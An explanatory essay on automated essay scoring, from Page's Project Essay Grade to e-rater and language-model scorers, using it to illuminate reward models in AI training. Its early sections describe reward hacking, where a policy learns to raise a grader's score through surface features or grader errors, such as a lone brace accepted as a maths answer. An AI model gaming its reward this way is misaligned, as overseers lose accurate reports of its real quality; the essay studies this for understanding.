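# What automated essay scoring teaches about scores and written critiques as AI feedback

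## Background: grading by machine, from student essays to AI training

Automated essay scoring uses software to mark written answers, usually after training it on marks that human readers gave to earlier answers. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, and large examinations have relied on it since the end of the 1990s. AI developers similarly train graders on human or AI judgments, use them to score a language model's answers, and adjust the model to raise its scores. Both students and language models in training have learned to raise their scores without writing better.

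### From Project Essay Grade to language models

Essays are expensive to mark. Blood points out in *Automated Essay Scoring* that a testing company has to hire readers, train them and pay them for long sittings, that candidates wait longer for results, and that the readers still differ in how severe they are. Until 1986, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the TOEFL test of English, tested second-language writing with multiple-choice questions about grammar and expression instead of asking candidates to write. Blood suspects that these problems were the reason.

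In *Making the Grade* (Viadero, 1995), Ellis Page recalls that as a high school English teacher in the early 1950s he took a box of papers home at weekends while the maths teachers did not. In December 1964, by then at the University of Connecticut, he started Project Essay Grade (PEG), and he published the first results in 1966. His 1967 paper, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, describes the first trial. At least four teachers marked each of 272 high school essays. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured thirty features of each, including commas, spelling errors and the total number of words. Page then used multiple regression to find the weighted sum of those measurements that best predicted the teachers' marks. The predictions correlated with the marks at 0.71, where 1 would be perfect.

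In a harder test, he applied the weights from one set of 138 essays to 138 others. He printed the correlations between four human judges and the computer under the heading "Which one is the computer?" The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and no judge stood out.

Page then set the project aside for decades, because students still wrote by hand and the personal computer did not yet exist. When he revived it in the 1990s, he had competition. Attali and Burstein (2006) report in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* that ETS has used its own engine, e-rater, since 1999. On the GMAT, the admission test for business schools, e-rater provided a second score alongside a human reader's.

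In 2012 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, offered prize money to speed up the development of automated essay scoring. Roland, writing for the broadcaster KQED, quoted the foundation's reason, which was that high cost and slow turnaround push school systems towards multiple-choice questions. Commercial vendors demonstrated their software first, and the foundation's report found that automated graders could replicate human scores, as Quillen (2012) noted in *Hewlett Automated-Essay-Grader Winners Announced*. The open competition that followed drew more than 250 teams, Education Week (2012) reported. A particle physicist, a weather-service data analyst and a graduate student shared the first prize of $60,000, and none of the winning teams had a background in education, according to Getting Smart's *Hewlett Foundation Announces Winners of Essay Scoring Technology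 Competition*. Their backgrounds are not very surprising, because the task was statistical. The physicist, Jason Tigg, described the winning kind of software as something that "predicts how an educator would hand-grade an essay".

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then made it possible for a teacher to score essays by machine without training a model. The teacher gives the LLM an essay and a rubric (the written grading criteria) and asks for a mark. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, gathered 65 studies of such scorers, all but three of them from 2024 and 2025. Agreement with human readers ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements most. Li and colleagues did not calculate an average,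 which would mean little with such a wide range. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reported one of the more hopeful results, finding that language models could reliably apply the complex official rubrics of a real national examination.

Some large exams have stayed closer to Page's method. The scoring engine for the version of TOEFL introduced in January 2026 still learns to predict human readers' marks from features of the text. *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (Manna, 2025) lists the number of sentences and word frequency among those features, along with subtler ones such as coherence. Texas has used an automated engine on its state school tests since December 2023, with people reviewing a quarter of the scores. State officials distinguish the engine from generative AI and estimate that marking by hand would cost an extra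 $15 million to $20 million a year. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 64,489 requests to rescore written answers on the reading exams in spring 2026, compared with 2,758 two years earlier. The state raised more than 13,300 scores as a result, but human readers had originally given 42% of those scores, so not all the corrections were to machine errors.

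### The construct and its proxy features

Page openly acknowledged that PEG did not measure what teachers cared about. He coined the word "trin" for a variable of intrinsic interest to a human judge, and "prox" for something a computer can measure that approximates or correlates with a trin.

His example was diction. No program of the time could tell whether a writer had chosen the right word, but a program could count how many words in an essay were missing from a list of common words. A student with better diction will probably use more of these uncommon words. In the first trial, the number of common words in an essay correlated with the teachers' marks at −0.48, so essays with more common words tended to get lower marks.

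Perelman, a critic of machine scoring, worked with three students to build a program that produces high-scoring gibberish. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), he replaces Page's terms with the more familiar "construct" and "proxy". The construct is the quality that a test or grader exists to measure, such as writing ability or, for a chatbot's answer, helpfulness. A proxy feature is a measurable property that tends to accompany the construct but that a writer can change without changing the construct. Many proxy features concern form, such as length, vocabulary, layout and stock phrases, and these are called surface features.

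Perelman also uses an analogy to show how a proxy feature fails. A visitor who sees a large library in a house will guess that the owner is well read, and will usually be right. But anyone can buy books, and interior decorators buy them by the foot. A student who memorises a list of long, rare words is doing what the decorator does. Raising a score by changing proxy features without improving the construct is called gaming. Page's correlation of −0.48 can't be relied on when students game the score, because it was measured on essays by teenagers who had no reason to add rare words to raise a machine's score.

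### How developers train a language model on a grader's scores

A program can grade a language model's work on some tasks by running its code or comparing its answer to a maths problem with the known solution. A request for an explanation or a recommendation rarely has one correct answer, as *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out, and the quality of a response depends on several things, from factual accuracy to organisation and style. People can judge such responses, but their judgments are expensive and noisy. Developers therefore build automated graders to stand in for human judges, for much the same reasons as the testing companies did.

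The model in training is the policy, and the score it receives is the reward. The procedure, a form of reinforcement learning, goes roughly like this:

1. People, or another AI model, judge a stock of answers. They either pick the better of two answers to the same prompt or give each answer a number.
2. The developer trains a grader on these judgments until it can predict them for answers it has not met before.
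3. The policy produces several answers to each of a batch of new prompts, and the grader scores every one.
4. An algorithm adjusts the policy's internal parameters so that the higher-scoring answers become more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, often for hundreds of rounds.

If people supply the judgments in step 1, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If an AI model supplies them, it is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The two methods are the same from step 3 onwards. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that RLAIF only moves the problem, because the grader inherits the blind spots of the model whose judgments it learned from. Developers can also skip the first two steps and give an existing language model a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains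 that the model assesses each criterion and the results are combined into a single reward.

Step 4 determines what the policy learns. A common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares the answers to one prompt with each other. It takes each answer's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy gives eight answers and the grader can only pass or fail them. If six pass, each of the six gets a push of about 0.5. If only one passes, it gets a push of about 2.5. A rare pass therefore gets a much larger push than a common one, even when the answer passed because the grader made a mistake.

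The policy also gets far more graded attempts than any student gets from a scoring engine. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained small policies for 300 rounds, each with 32 prompts and eight answers per prompt. Even in this modest experiment, one run produced 76,800 graded answers.

A scalar grader outputs only a number or a preference between two answers. A critique-based grader writes an assessment, which may be shown or hidden, before the number or instead of it. An "LLM judge" is any large language model used as a grader, so it can be either kind, depending on whether it writes anything before it scores. An LLM judge that reasons in words first is a reasoning judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds from the same family of models. Some gave a score from 0 to 9 directly,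 and others reasoned first.

The critique normally doesn't reach the policy. Standard reinforcement learning reduces the judge's evaluation to a single number. *LLM-as-a-Coach* calls this an information bottleneck, because the algorithm can't distinguish between two answers with the same score, whatever the judge wrote about them. A critique can then help only if writing it leads the judge to a more accurate score.

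The training judge is the grader whose scores the policy learns to raise. The gold judge is a stronger grader that researchers keep out of the policy's training and use as their best available measure of quality. Lyu and colleagues, who worked with maths problems, used a rule-based program that checked the final answer as their gold judge. Liu and colleagues had no such program for open-ended requests, so they used a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, which is a weaker guarantee of quality because a model can itself be fooled.

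With both judges, researchers can see reward hacking, in which a policy learns to raise the training judge's score without a matching gain in real quality. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for cases where a higher proxy reward makes the true objective worse. Liu and colleagues found this pattern with their non-reasoning judges. As training went on, the policies' scores from the training judge kept rising while their scores from the gold judge started to fall.

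### Honest work and work made for the grader

Both fields train a grader on marks given to honest work, then use it on work made to score well. Essay-scoring researchers have known about this problem for decades. Page and a colleague called it the "defensive objection" in 1995, and Attali and Burstein wrote that a scoring engine may succeed only where everyone writes in good faith. Viadero had already met a student who did not, Nicolas Wright, who was one of the first to try PEG in a school. He got a high score for a grammatical essay arguing that an outdoor recreation club would be too dangerous because of rabid aardvarks and tsunamis in the swimming pools.

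The researchers answered that few students would risk a real examination on a stunt, and that teachers could not coach for the proxy features because Page's team did not plan to disclose them. Both points are reasonable for students, though the second holds only while the features stay secret. Neither applies to a policy, for which a bad attempt means only one low score among eight. With thousands of scored answers, the algorithm can find whatever the grader rewards without a leaked list of features, and without anyone intending it. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier findings that LLM judges will mark a lone opening brace, "{", as a correct answer to a maths problem, and that a policy can learn to give such answers instead of solving the problem.

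Wang and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that high scores and good answers tend to go together early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were scarce in the grader's training data, where the score depends mainly on superficial features that correlate with quality.

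Making a learned grader write a critique before it gives a score might make it harder to fool with surface features. A grader that has to explain what is wrong with the aardvark essay seems less likely to be swayed by its grammar. But the same model writes the critique and gives the score, so fluent, confident padding may earn an approving critique as well. Experiments are needed to test whether critiques help, both on fixed sets of answers and while a policy is being trained against the grader.

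## How an essay scorer turns text into a number

E-rater is the easiest commercial scoring engine to follow from text to score, because ETS has disclosed more about it than rival vendors have about theirs. Perelman chose to critique it for that reason in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. Its first version used more than sixty features of an essay. Attali and Burstein describe the second version, which uses ten, and list them all.

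### One essay through e-rater

Attali and Burstein print a sample essay of about 280 words by a student who grew up in Korea. The student argues that people should choose their own goals in life and gives the example of a doctor who was unhappy in her job and became a teacher. The English is fluent but has slips, such as "he/she have succeed".

Four of e-rater's features are the rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. To find grammatical errors, the software counts how often pairs of neighbouring words and parts of speech occur in a large body of edited text. It then searches the student's essay for pairs that are much rarer than expected from those counts, which should include "have succeed". Style errors include overused words and very long or very short sentences.

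A long essay has room for more errors than a short one, so e-rater divides each error count by the number of words. Many essays have no errors of a given kind, which would leave many rates at zero, so e-rater adds one to every count before dividing, then takes the logarithm of the rate. Before the logarithm, a flawless 400-word essay therefore has a rate of 1 in 400, lower than the 1 in 100 for a flawless 100-word essay. This is defensible, since 400 clean words are better evidence of accuracy than 100, but it means that the feature still depends partly on length, which it was supposed to exclude.

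Two more features describe vocabulary: how common the essay's words are in general English, and how many letters they have on average. Another two compare the essay's words with those in essays on the same topic that human readers have already marked. Each word *i* in the essay gets a weight:

W_i = (F_i / MaxF) × log(N / N_i)

F_i is the number of times the word occurs in the essay, and MaxF is the same count for the essay's most frequent word. N is the number of training essays, and N_i is the number of those that contain the word. A word gets a high weight if the student uses it often and few training essays contain it. E-rater makes a similar list of weights for the training essays at each mark from 1 to 6, then calculates how closely the student's list resembles each of the six. One feature is the mark whose list is most similar to the student's, and the other is how similar the student's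 list is to the one for the top mark.

The last two features are organization and development. A program trained on human-annotated essays divides the text into "discourse elements", such as introductory material, main points, supporting ideas and a conclusion. Organization measures how far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph template, which has an introduction, three main points with a supporting idea for each, and a conclusion. The sample essay has two main points and one supporting idea, so it is three elements short. Adding main points beyond the third would not improve this measure. Development is the average length of the elements. The sample has nine labelled segments, so they average about 31 words if all of them count.

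E-rater then puts all ten features on a common scale by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Finally, it rescales the totals to have the same mean and standard deviation as a human reader's marks.

The weights usually come from a regression, as Page's did. Deane and Quinlan (2010) explain in *What automated analyses of corpora can tell us about students' writing skills* that ETS staff fit the regression to the average of two trained readers' marks. They add that ETS chose the features to maximise prediction, which is not the same as covering everything that matters in writing.

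Attali and Burstein fitted such models to more than 25,000 essays by school students and by GMAT and TOEFL candidates. Organization and development generally got the largest weights, and organization alone got 31% to 33% of the weight in the models for grades 7, 9 and 10. The two topic-vocabulary features together averaged only 15%. Even in the GMAT task that asks candidates to criticise a flawed argument, the other eight features had more than 70% of the weight.

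### Why organization and development both carry length

Attali and Burstein wrote that they had taken great care to keep their measures relatively independent of essay length. That is hard to reconcile with how organization and development are calculated. Organization rises with the number of elements, at least until the template is full, and development is their average length. Multiplying the two quantities gives the number of words in the essay. If a student divides the same 280 words into more elements, each element gets shorter, so the student can raise both features only by writing more.

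Attali and Donald Powers replaced both features with essay length in a 2008 analysis, as Deane and Quinlan recount. Perelman argues that they could do this only because the features tracked word count so closely. A 2018 study by Ramineni and Williamson, which Barkaoui and Woodworth cite, found that e-rater seemed to give more weight than human readers do to organization and development, and occasionally less to content.

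Still, there is some reason to reward length. Deane and Quinlan suggest that a writer who struggles to get words onto the page has less attention left for ideas. If so, students who write more in a timed test would also tend to write better. In 17,586 school essays, they found a cluster of features that consisted mostly of essay length, along with words such as "although" that signal a more complex argument. In two smaller sets of essays with human marks, this cluster correlated with the marks at 0.48 and 0.53.

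Human readers may also reward length for its own sake. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* reports that length affected the marks of highly trained readers beyond what the students' language proficiency could explain. Researchers disagree about whether this effect is bias or fairly reflects part of writing skill. Either way, a scorer trained to reproduce the marks will reproduce the effect.

### How a proxy feature gains weight

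A small calculation shows how regression turns a correlation into a weight. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real scorer. Suppose a scorer has only two features, essay length and some measure of content, both on a standardised scale. Length correlates with human marks at 0.7, content correlates with them at 0.6, and the two features correlate with each other at 0.4. The regression weights are then:

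Length: (0.7 − 0.6 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.55

Content: (0.6 − 0.7 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.38

Together the two features predict the marks with a multiple correlation of about 0.78. Length gets the larger weight because the content measure misses some things that readers reward, and longer essays tend to have more of those things. The formula uses only correlations, so it gives the same weights whether length causes good marks or merely accompanies them.

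If a student pads an essay by two standard deviations of length without changing the content, the predicted mark rises by 2 × 0.55, or about 1.1 standard deviations of the human marks. Improving the content by two standard deviations without writing more is much harder, and it raises the predicted mark by only about 0.76.

E-rater's final step would enlarge the gain. Predicted marks vary less than human ones, with a standard deviation 0.78 times as large in this example, so e-rater stretches them to match. This raises the gain from 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations. The human marks in Attali and Burstein's data had a mean of 3.67 and a standard deviation of 1.31 on the six-point scale, so an average essay would go from about 3.7 to about 5.5. The real e-rater would probably raise the mark by less, because organization stops rising once the template is full and separate filters look for essays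 written in bad faith.

The scorer in this example also relies on length more than the human readers did. The readers' marks correlate with length at 0.7, while the predicted marks correlate with it at 0.7 / 0.78, or about 0.90. This happens in any regression of this kind because the prediction leaves out whatever the features fail to explain. If readers reward a witty argument and no feature measures wit, the measured features, including length, account for more of the machine's mark than of the readers'.

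The weights do not have to come from regression, and the same two features can be combined in other ways:

| Weighting | Correlation with human marks | Correlation with length | Gain from padding by two standard deviations, after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression weights | 0.782 | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| Equal weights | 0.777 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| Content only | 0.600 | 0.40 | 0 |

Equal weights barely reduce the accuracy of prediction, and they slightly reduce the reliance on length. *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays* (Attali, 2007) reports a similar result for ETS's real engine: a version with equal weights was as reliable as the standard one and correlated significantly less with essay length. But padding an essay still raises its score under equal weights. To prevent this, the scorer has to drop length altogether. In the example, that lowers the share of the variation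 in marks it can explain from 61% to 36%, a large loss for a vendor whose product has to match human readers.

The starting figure of 0.7 comes from short timed tests. Perelman gathered results from College Board reports and his own classes at MIT. Length accounted for 40–60% of the variation in marks when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. The tests and students also differed, so time may not be the whole explanation. Explaining 10% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3, and replacing 0.7 with 0.3 in the example cuts the weight on length from 0.55 to 0.07. A scorer trained on 25-minute essays would therefore be badly calibrated for coursework.

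### Whether later designs stopped relying on length

A better measure of content should reduce the weight on length. If the content measure in the example correlated with the marks at 0.9 and with length at 0.7, the weight on length would drop to about 0.14. Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, found that the 1999 version of ETS's e-rater explained little about human marks on TOEFL essays beyond what length alone explained. The 2001 version depended less on length because it made more use of topical content and of the complexity and diversity of vocabulary. ETS has never removed length from its scoring entirely, and the engine for the 2026 TOEFL still counts an essay's sentences.

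The Intelligent Essay Assessor, which Pearson sells, took a different approach, latent semantic analysis. The method starts with a large table of which words occur in which documents, then compresses it so that words used in similar contexts get similar coordinates. An essay's position depends on the words in it, and the program can compare that position with those of essays that readers have already marked. Attali and Burstein say the system in a sense treats every word as a small feature, and they cite its developers' view that content is the most important part of its scores.

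It is hard to say whether this reduced the reliance on length. Scorers often compare essays by the angle between their positions, which depends on the proportions of different words rather than their number, so repeating an essay should not raise its score. However, a longer essay has more room for the topic's vocabulary. Perelman suspected that Pearson's engine, like e-rater, mainly counted words and errors, but Pearson had disclosed too little for him to check.

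Neural scorers removed the need for hand-built features. A typical design from the late 2010s uses a recurrent network, which reads an essay word by word and produces a list of numbers after each word. The scorer averages these lists and converts the average into a mark. The network doesn't receive the essay's length as an input, and averaging should remove most traces of it.

In *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, Jeon and Strube (2021) suspected that neural scorers were using length anyway. In ASAP, the standard dataset, which came from the 2012 Hewlett competition, essay length correlated with human marks at 0.70 on average. They built a simple network and let length affect its scores by dividing the sum of the network's outputs by the average length of essays on that question, instead of by the essay's own length, so short essays ended up with smaller numbers.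 Agreement with human readers, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.736 to 0.766, compared with the 0.764 that more elaborate neural scorers had reached.

Jeon and Strube repeated the test on TOEFL essays, where the correlation between length and marks was lower, at 0.59. The same change did not improve accuracy there, which went from 64.2% to 64.0%. They concluded that some of the success of earlier neural scorers may have come from the strong link between length and marks in ASAP.

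The results for individual questions complicate that reading. ASAP has eight questions, and about 70% of the improvement came from one of them, where agreement rose from 0.536 to 0.706. That question had the weakest correlation between length and marks. If the network improved because it could now use length, the largest gain should not have been on that question.

To counter the influence of length, Jeon and Strube gave the network some information about content. They sorted the training essays into low-, middle- and high-scoring groups and measured how far the words of a new essay diverged from those of each group:

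KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is how often word *x* occurs in the group, q(x) is how often it occurs in the new essay, and the sum runs over the words. The three results went into the network alongside its averaged outputs. Agreement on ASAP rose to 0.772, and accuracy on the TOEFL essays to 66.9%. Replacing the recurrent network with XLNet, a large network already trained on general text, raised the figures to 0.786 and 72.8%.

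These improvements in predicting marks are real, but they don't show that the scorer relied less on length. Jeon and Strube judged success by how well the new scores agreed with the marks, not by how closely they followed word count, and agreement can improve while the reliance on length stays the same. The content measure may itself partly reflect length, since a short essay uses fewer of a group's words and so tends to diverge more from all three groups.

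XLNet is a transformer, a type of network that processes each word in the context of the words around it. Mayfield and Black (2020), in *Should You Fine-Tune BERT for Automated Essay Scoring?*, tested BERT, an earlier and better-known transformer, on five of the ASAP questions. In one of their two approaches, called fine-tuning, they added a final layer to BERT and adjusted the whole network on marked essays. Its scores matched readers' scores about as well as those from a much older method based on which short sequences of words and letters an essay contains, but training took roughly 30 to 100 times as long.

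Mayfield and Black also used BERT as a feature extractor. They left the network unchanged, took the 768 numbers it produced for each essay, and fitted an ordinary statistical model to them. Agreement ranged from 0.59 to 0.75, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 for the older method. The worst scorer, which gave each word a fixed list of numbers and averaged the lists across the essay, ranged from 0.36 to 0.60. They thought this was because individual keywords matter a great deal in essay scoring. Another possible reason, which they did not test, is that averaging discards the essay's length, whereas a record of the sequences in an essay grows with its length.

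The evidence on length is indirect for transformers. When Jeon and Strube added essay length to XLNet in the same way as before, agreement rose only from 0.766 to 0.767. They took this to support the view that networks trained on large amounts of text learn real linguistic features. But the result would look the same if XLNet had already picked up the essay's length from the full text.

When a prompted language model scores essays, nobody has fitted it to the exam's marks, so any preference it has for long essays must come from its earlier training. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compared how strongly essay length correlated with marks from models and from human readers. On ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of student essays, length correlated with the human marks at 0.71 and much less with the model's. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English,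 the model's marks had the stronger correlation with length, at 0.33 compared with 0.18 for the readers'. The model still relied on length, but not to the same degree as the readers on either collection.

The paper suggests that on ASAP 2.0 the model's scores followed the rubric's content criteria more strictly. That may be right, but a less accurate scorer would also correlate less with length, because random errors weaken all its correlations. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models' scores matched readers' scores less closely than those of older machine-learning methods did. Fine-tuning a language model on human marks can improve its accuracy, but it also puts the readers' preference for length back into the training data.

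The designers of e-rater could look up the weight on development and lower it by hand. A language model has no single weight for length, so researchers have to change the text and see whether the mark changes. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that padding answers with meaningless text did not raise a language-model scorer's marks.

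## What agreement with human readers shows and hides

Test makers usually judge a scoring engine by its agreement with human readers, meaning how closely its marks match theirs on the same essays. Vendors have used agreement figures to sell their engines. But the figures depend heavily on how researchers calculate them, and they mostly come from essays by students who were not trying to fool a machine.

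### Measuring agreement

Exact agreement is the percentage of essays that get the same mark from both raters. Adjacent agreement is the percentage with marks one point apart, and many studies add the two together. On a six-point scale, two people picking marks at random would match exactly on 17% of essays, and would match exactly or come within one point on 44%, according to *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000). Real marks cluster on part of the scale, which makes chance agreement even more common.

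Correlation measures whether the essays that one rater marks highly also get high marks from the other. It doesn't measure severity, so an engine that gave every essay one point more than the human reader did would still correlate perfectly with the reader. The standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between the two raters' average marks divided by the standard deviation of the marks, would reveal this gap. An SMD of 0 means that the two raters' average marks are the same.

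Quadratic weighted kappa is sensitive to both problems:

κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), where w_ij = (i − j)²

O_ij is the number of essays that the reader marked *i* and the engine marked *j*. E_ij is the number that chance would produce: the essays the reader marked *i*, times the essays the engine marked *j*, divided by the total number of essays. Because the weight is a square, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. Here are ten invented essays on a scale from 1 to 4:

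| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Engine A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Engine B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Both engines match the reader on six essays. Engine A misses the other four by one point each, so its weighted disagreements add up to 4. The total expected by chance is 17, so its kappa is 1 − 4/17, or about 0.76. Engine B misses the other four by two points each. Its total is 16, compared with 21 expected by chance, so its kappa is about 0.24.

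An engine that gave all ten essays a 3 would match the reader three times and get a kappa of 0, which seems right. Kappa penalizes an engine less for scoring every essay exactly one point too high. If the scale were extended to 5, that engine would never match the reader but would still get a kappa of 0.68.

### Why two readers set the standard

Essays have no answer key, and human readers need training and monitoring to stay consistent, as Zhang (2013) notes in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*. Even trained readers disagree. Powers and colleagues found that pairs of them gave the same mark to essays from the GRE, the admission test for graduate schools, 68% of the time and came within a point of each other 99% of the time. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* reports that 96 candidates appealed against their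 essay marks in Estonia's 2024 school-leaving exam, and 60% of the appeals led to a higher score. An engine can't reasonably be expected to match readers better than they match each other, so agreement between two readers became the usual standard for judging engines.

Scoring engines sometimes agree with human readers more closely than the readers agree with each other. Powers and colleagues cite a 1997 study of Page's method on essays by prospective teachers, in which pairs of readers correlated at 0.65 and the computer correlated with readers at 0.72. The computer can have the higher correlation without being a better judge than a reader. Suppose each reader's mark combines something all readers respond to with that reader's own random error. If two readers correlate at 0.65, a score that captured the shared part perfectly would correlate with either reader at √0.65, or about 0.81. The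 computer's scores contain no random error, so their correlation with readers can exceed 0.65 even if they miss much of what readers share.

### The Hewlett study and its critics

The best-known study of agreement between machine and human scores is the one behind the Hewlett Foundation's claim that machines could replicate human scores. Mark Shermis, an education researcher, and Ben Hamner presented it in April 2012. Nine vendors ran their engines on answers to eight prompts from six American states. The full collection had 22,029 answers, and the results come from 4,343 that the vendors had not trained on. Prompt 2 had separate marks for content and language conventions, so there were nine sets of marks.

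Shermis and Hamner concluded that the engines produced scores similar to human ones. The University of Akron, where Shermis was a dean, announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy". The figures below come from Perelman's *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), which reprints them to dispute that conclusion. The engine columns show the median of the nine engines.

| Prompt | Mark the engines had to predict | Exact agreement, two readers | Exact agreement, engine | Kappa, two readers | Kappa, engine |
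|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of both readers | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2, content | First reader | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2, conventions | First reader | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Higher of the two | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Higher of the two | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Higher of the two | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Higher of the two | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
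| 7 | Sum of both readers | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 8 | Sum of both readers | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

On kappa, the median engine beat the readers on five of the nine sets of marks. On exact agreement it beat them on two.

The study acknowledged that its correlations might have been higher if the vendors had not had to predict whole numbers, and that the essays had lost their paragraph breaks. It reported no tests of statistical significance. Eleven months later, Shermis told a reporter that major vendors had made it a condition of the study that no such tests be run.

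Perelman's main objection is that the study held readers and engines to different standards. It compared each reader with the other reader, but compared each engine with a "resolved score" that combined the readers' marks or chose between them. On prompts 3 to 6, which supplied 55% of the answers, the resolved score was the higher of the two marks. Perelman compares this to two people applying for a job as a reader. The employer checks the first applicant's marks against one existing reader's, but tells the second that theirs will be checked against the higher of two readers' marks, so the second only has to round up when in doubt. On those four prompts, the resolved scores averaged 0.12 to 0.18 points above the readers' averages, and the engines' averages were mostly higher than the readers' too.

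Perelman also doubts that the study was about writing. The rubrics for prompts 3 to 6 gave credit for understanding a text. For one prompt, students had to describe the obstacles that the builders of the Empire State Building faced in trying to dock airships there, and the scoring notes listed the acceptable answers. Perelman, who had last taken a programming class in 1967, thought he could write a program to mark it by counting key phrases. The answers were also short, averaging between 99 and 173 words on prompts 3 to 7.

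His objection to the resolved score is right, but its effect varies by prompt. The sum of two marks contains less random error than one mark, so an engine's scores correlate more strongly with the sum than with a single reader's marks. If two readers' marks correlate at *r*, using their sum multiplies the engine's correlation by about √(2 / (1 + r)). On prompts 1, 7 and 8, the median engine correlated with the sum at 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70. Dividing by this factor gives correlations with a single reader of about 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63. The readers correlated with each other at 0.73, 0.72 and 0.61, so the typical engine still agreed with a reader as well as a second reader did on these prompts.

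Perelman's own comparison of exact agreement has the opposite fault of favoring the readers. He points out that their exact agreement on prompt 1 was 0.17 higher than the best engine's. But the readers were matching each other on a six-point scale, while the engines had to match a sum between 2 and 12.

Only prompt 2 compares the engines and the second reader on equal terms, because both were measured against the first reader. The second reader did clearly better, with a kappa of 0.80 on content against 0.74 for the best engine. Readers also did better than the median engine on prompts 3 and 4, even though the use of the resolved score should have helped the engines. The engines did better on prompts 5 and 6, but the comparison there favours them too much to support a conclusion.

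The claim that engines in general matched human readers is therefore not supported. But on some prompts, including two of the three with long essays, a typical commercial engine in 2012 agreed with a human reader about as well as another reader would. The long-essay results also count against Perelman's suggestion that the human advantage was greatest on longer pieces of writing. The students wrote for state exams that people marked, so these figures don't show what happens when writers try to get a high score from an engine.

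### What validation asks beyond agreement

The measurement theorist Michael Kane describes validation as building an argument from a performance to a decision. For an essay exam, the argument has four steps: the mark fairly reflects this essay, the candidate would get a similar mark on another topic or from another scorer, the mark reflects how well the candidate writes outside the exam, and the mark is a sound basis for admitting or rejecting the candidate. Each step needs its own evidence. Agreement with human readers mainly supports the first step, and only if the readers marked the right things.

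Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) turned this kind of thinking into guidelines for automated scoring in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. They ask for five kinds of evidence, of which agreement is one. The others are:

- a fit between what the engine can score and the purpose of the test
- links between the scores and independent measures
- scores that generalise across tasks and versions of the test
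- acceptable consequences for candidates, including particular groups of them

In practice, people pay most attention to the numerical thresholds for agreement. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's school tests, uses three from Williamson and colleagues. Kappa between engine and human should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two readers, and the SMD should be no larger than 0.15 in either direction. The first threshold is 0.70 because a correlation of that size accounts for about half the variation in marks (0.7 squared is 0.49). In the Hewlett study, 28 of the engines' 81 kappas fell below 0.70, compared with one of the nine kappas between human readers.

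These thresholds are not very demanding. Jeon and Strube found that essay length alone correlated with human marks at 0.70, on average, in data from the Hewlett competition. If an engine rescales its scores to the readers' mean and standard deviation, as e-rater does, kappa equals the correlation and the SMD is zero. A program that only counted words would therefore reach a kappa of about 0.70 on an average prompt, before rounding. The readers' own kappas averaged about 0.75, so the program would be within 0.10 of them. It would fail on some prompts, but it would come surprisingly close to meeting an industry standard.

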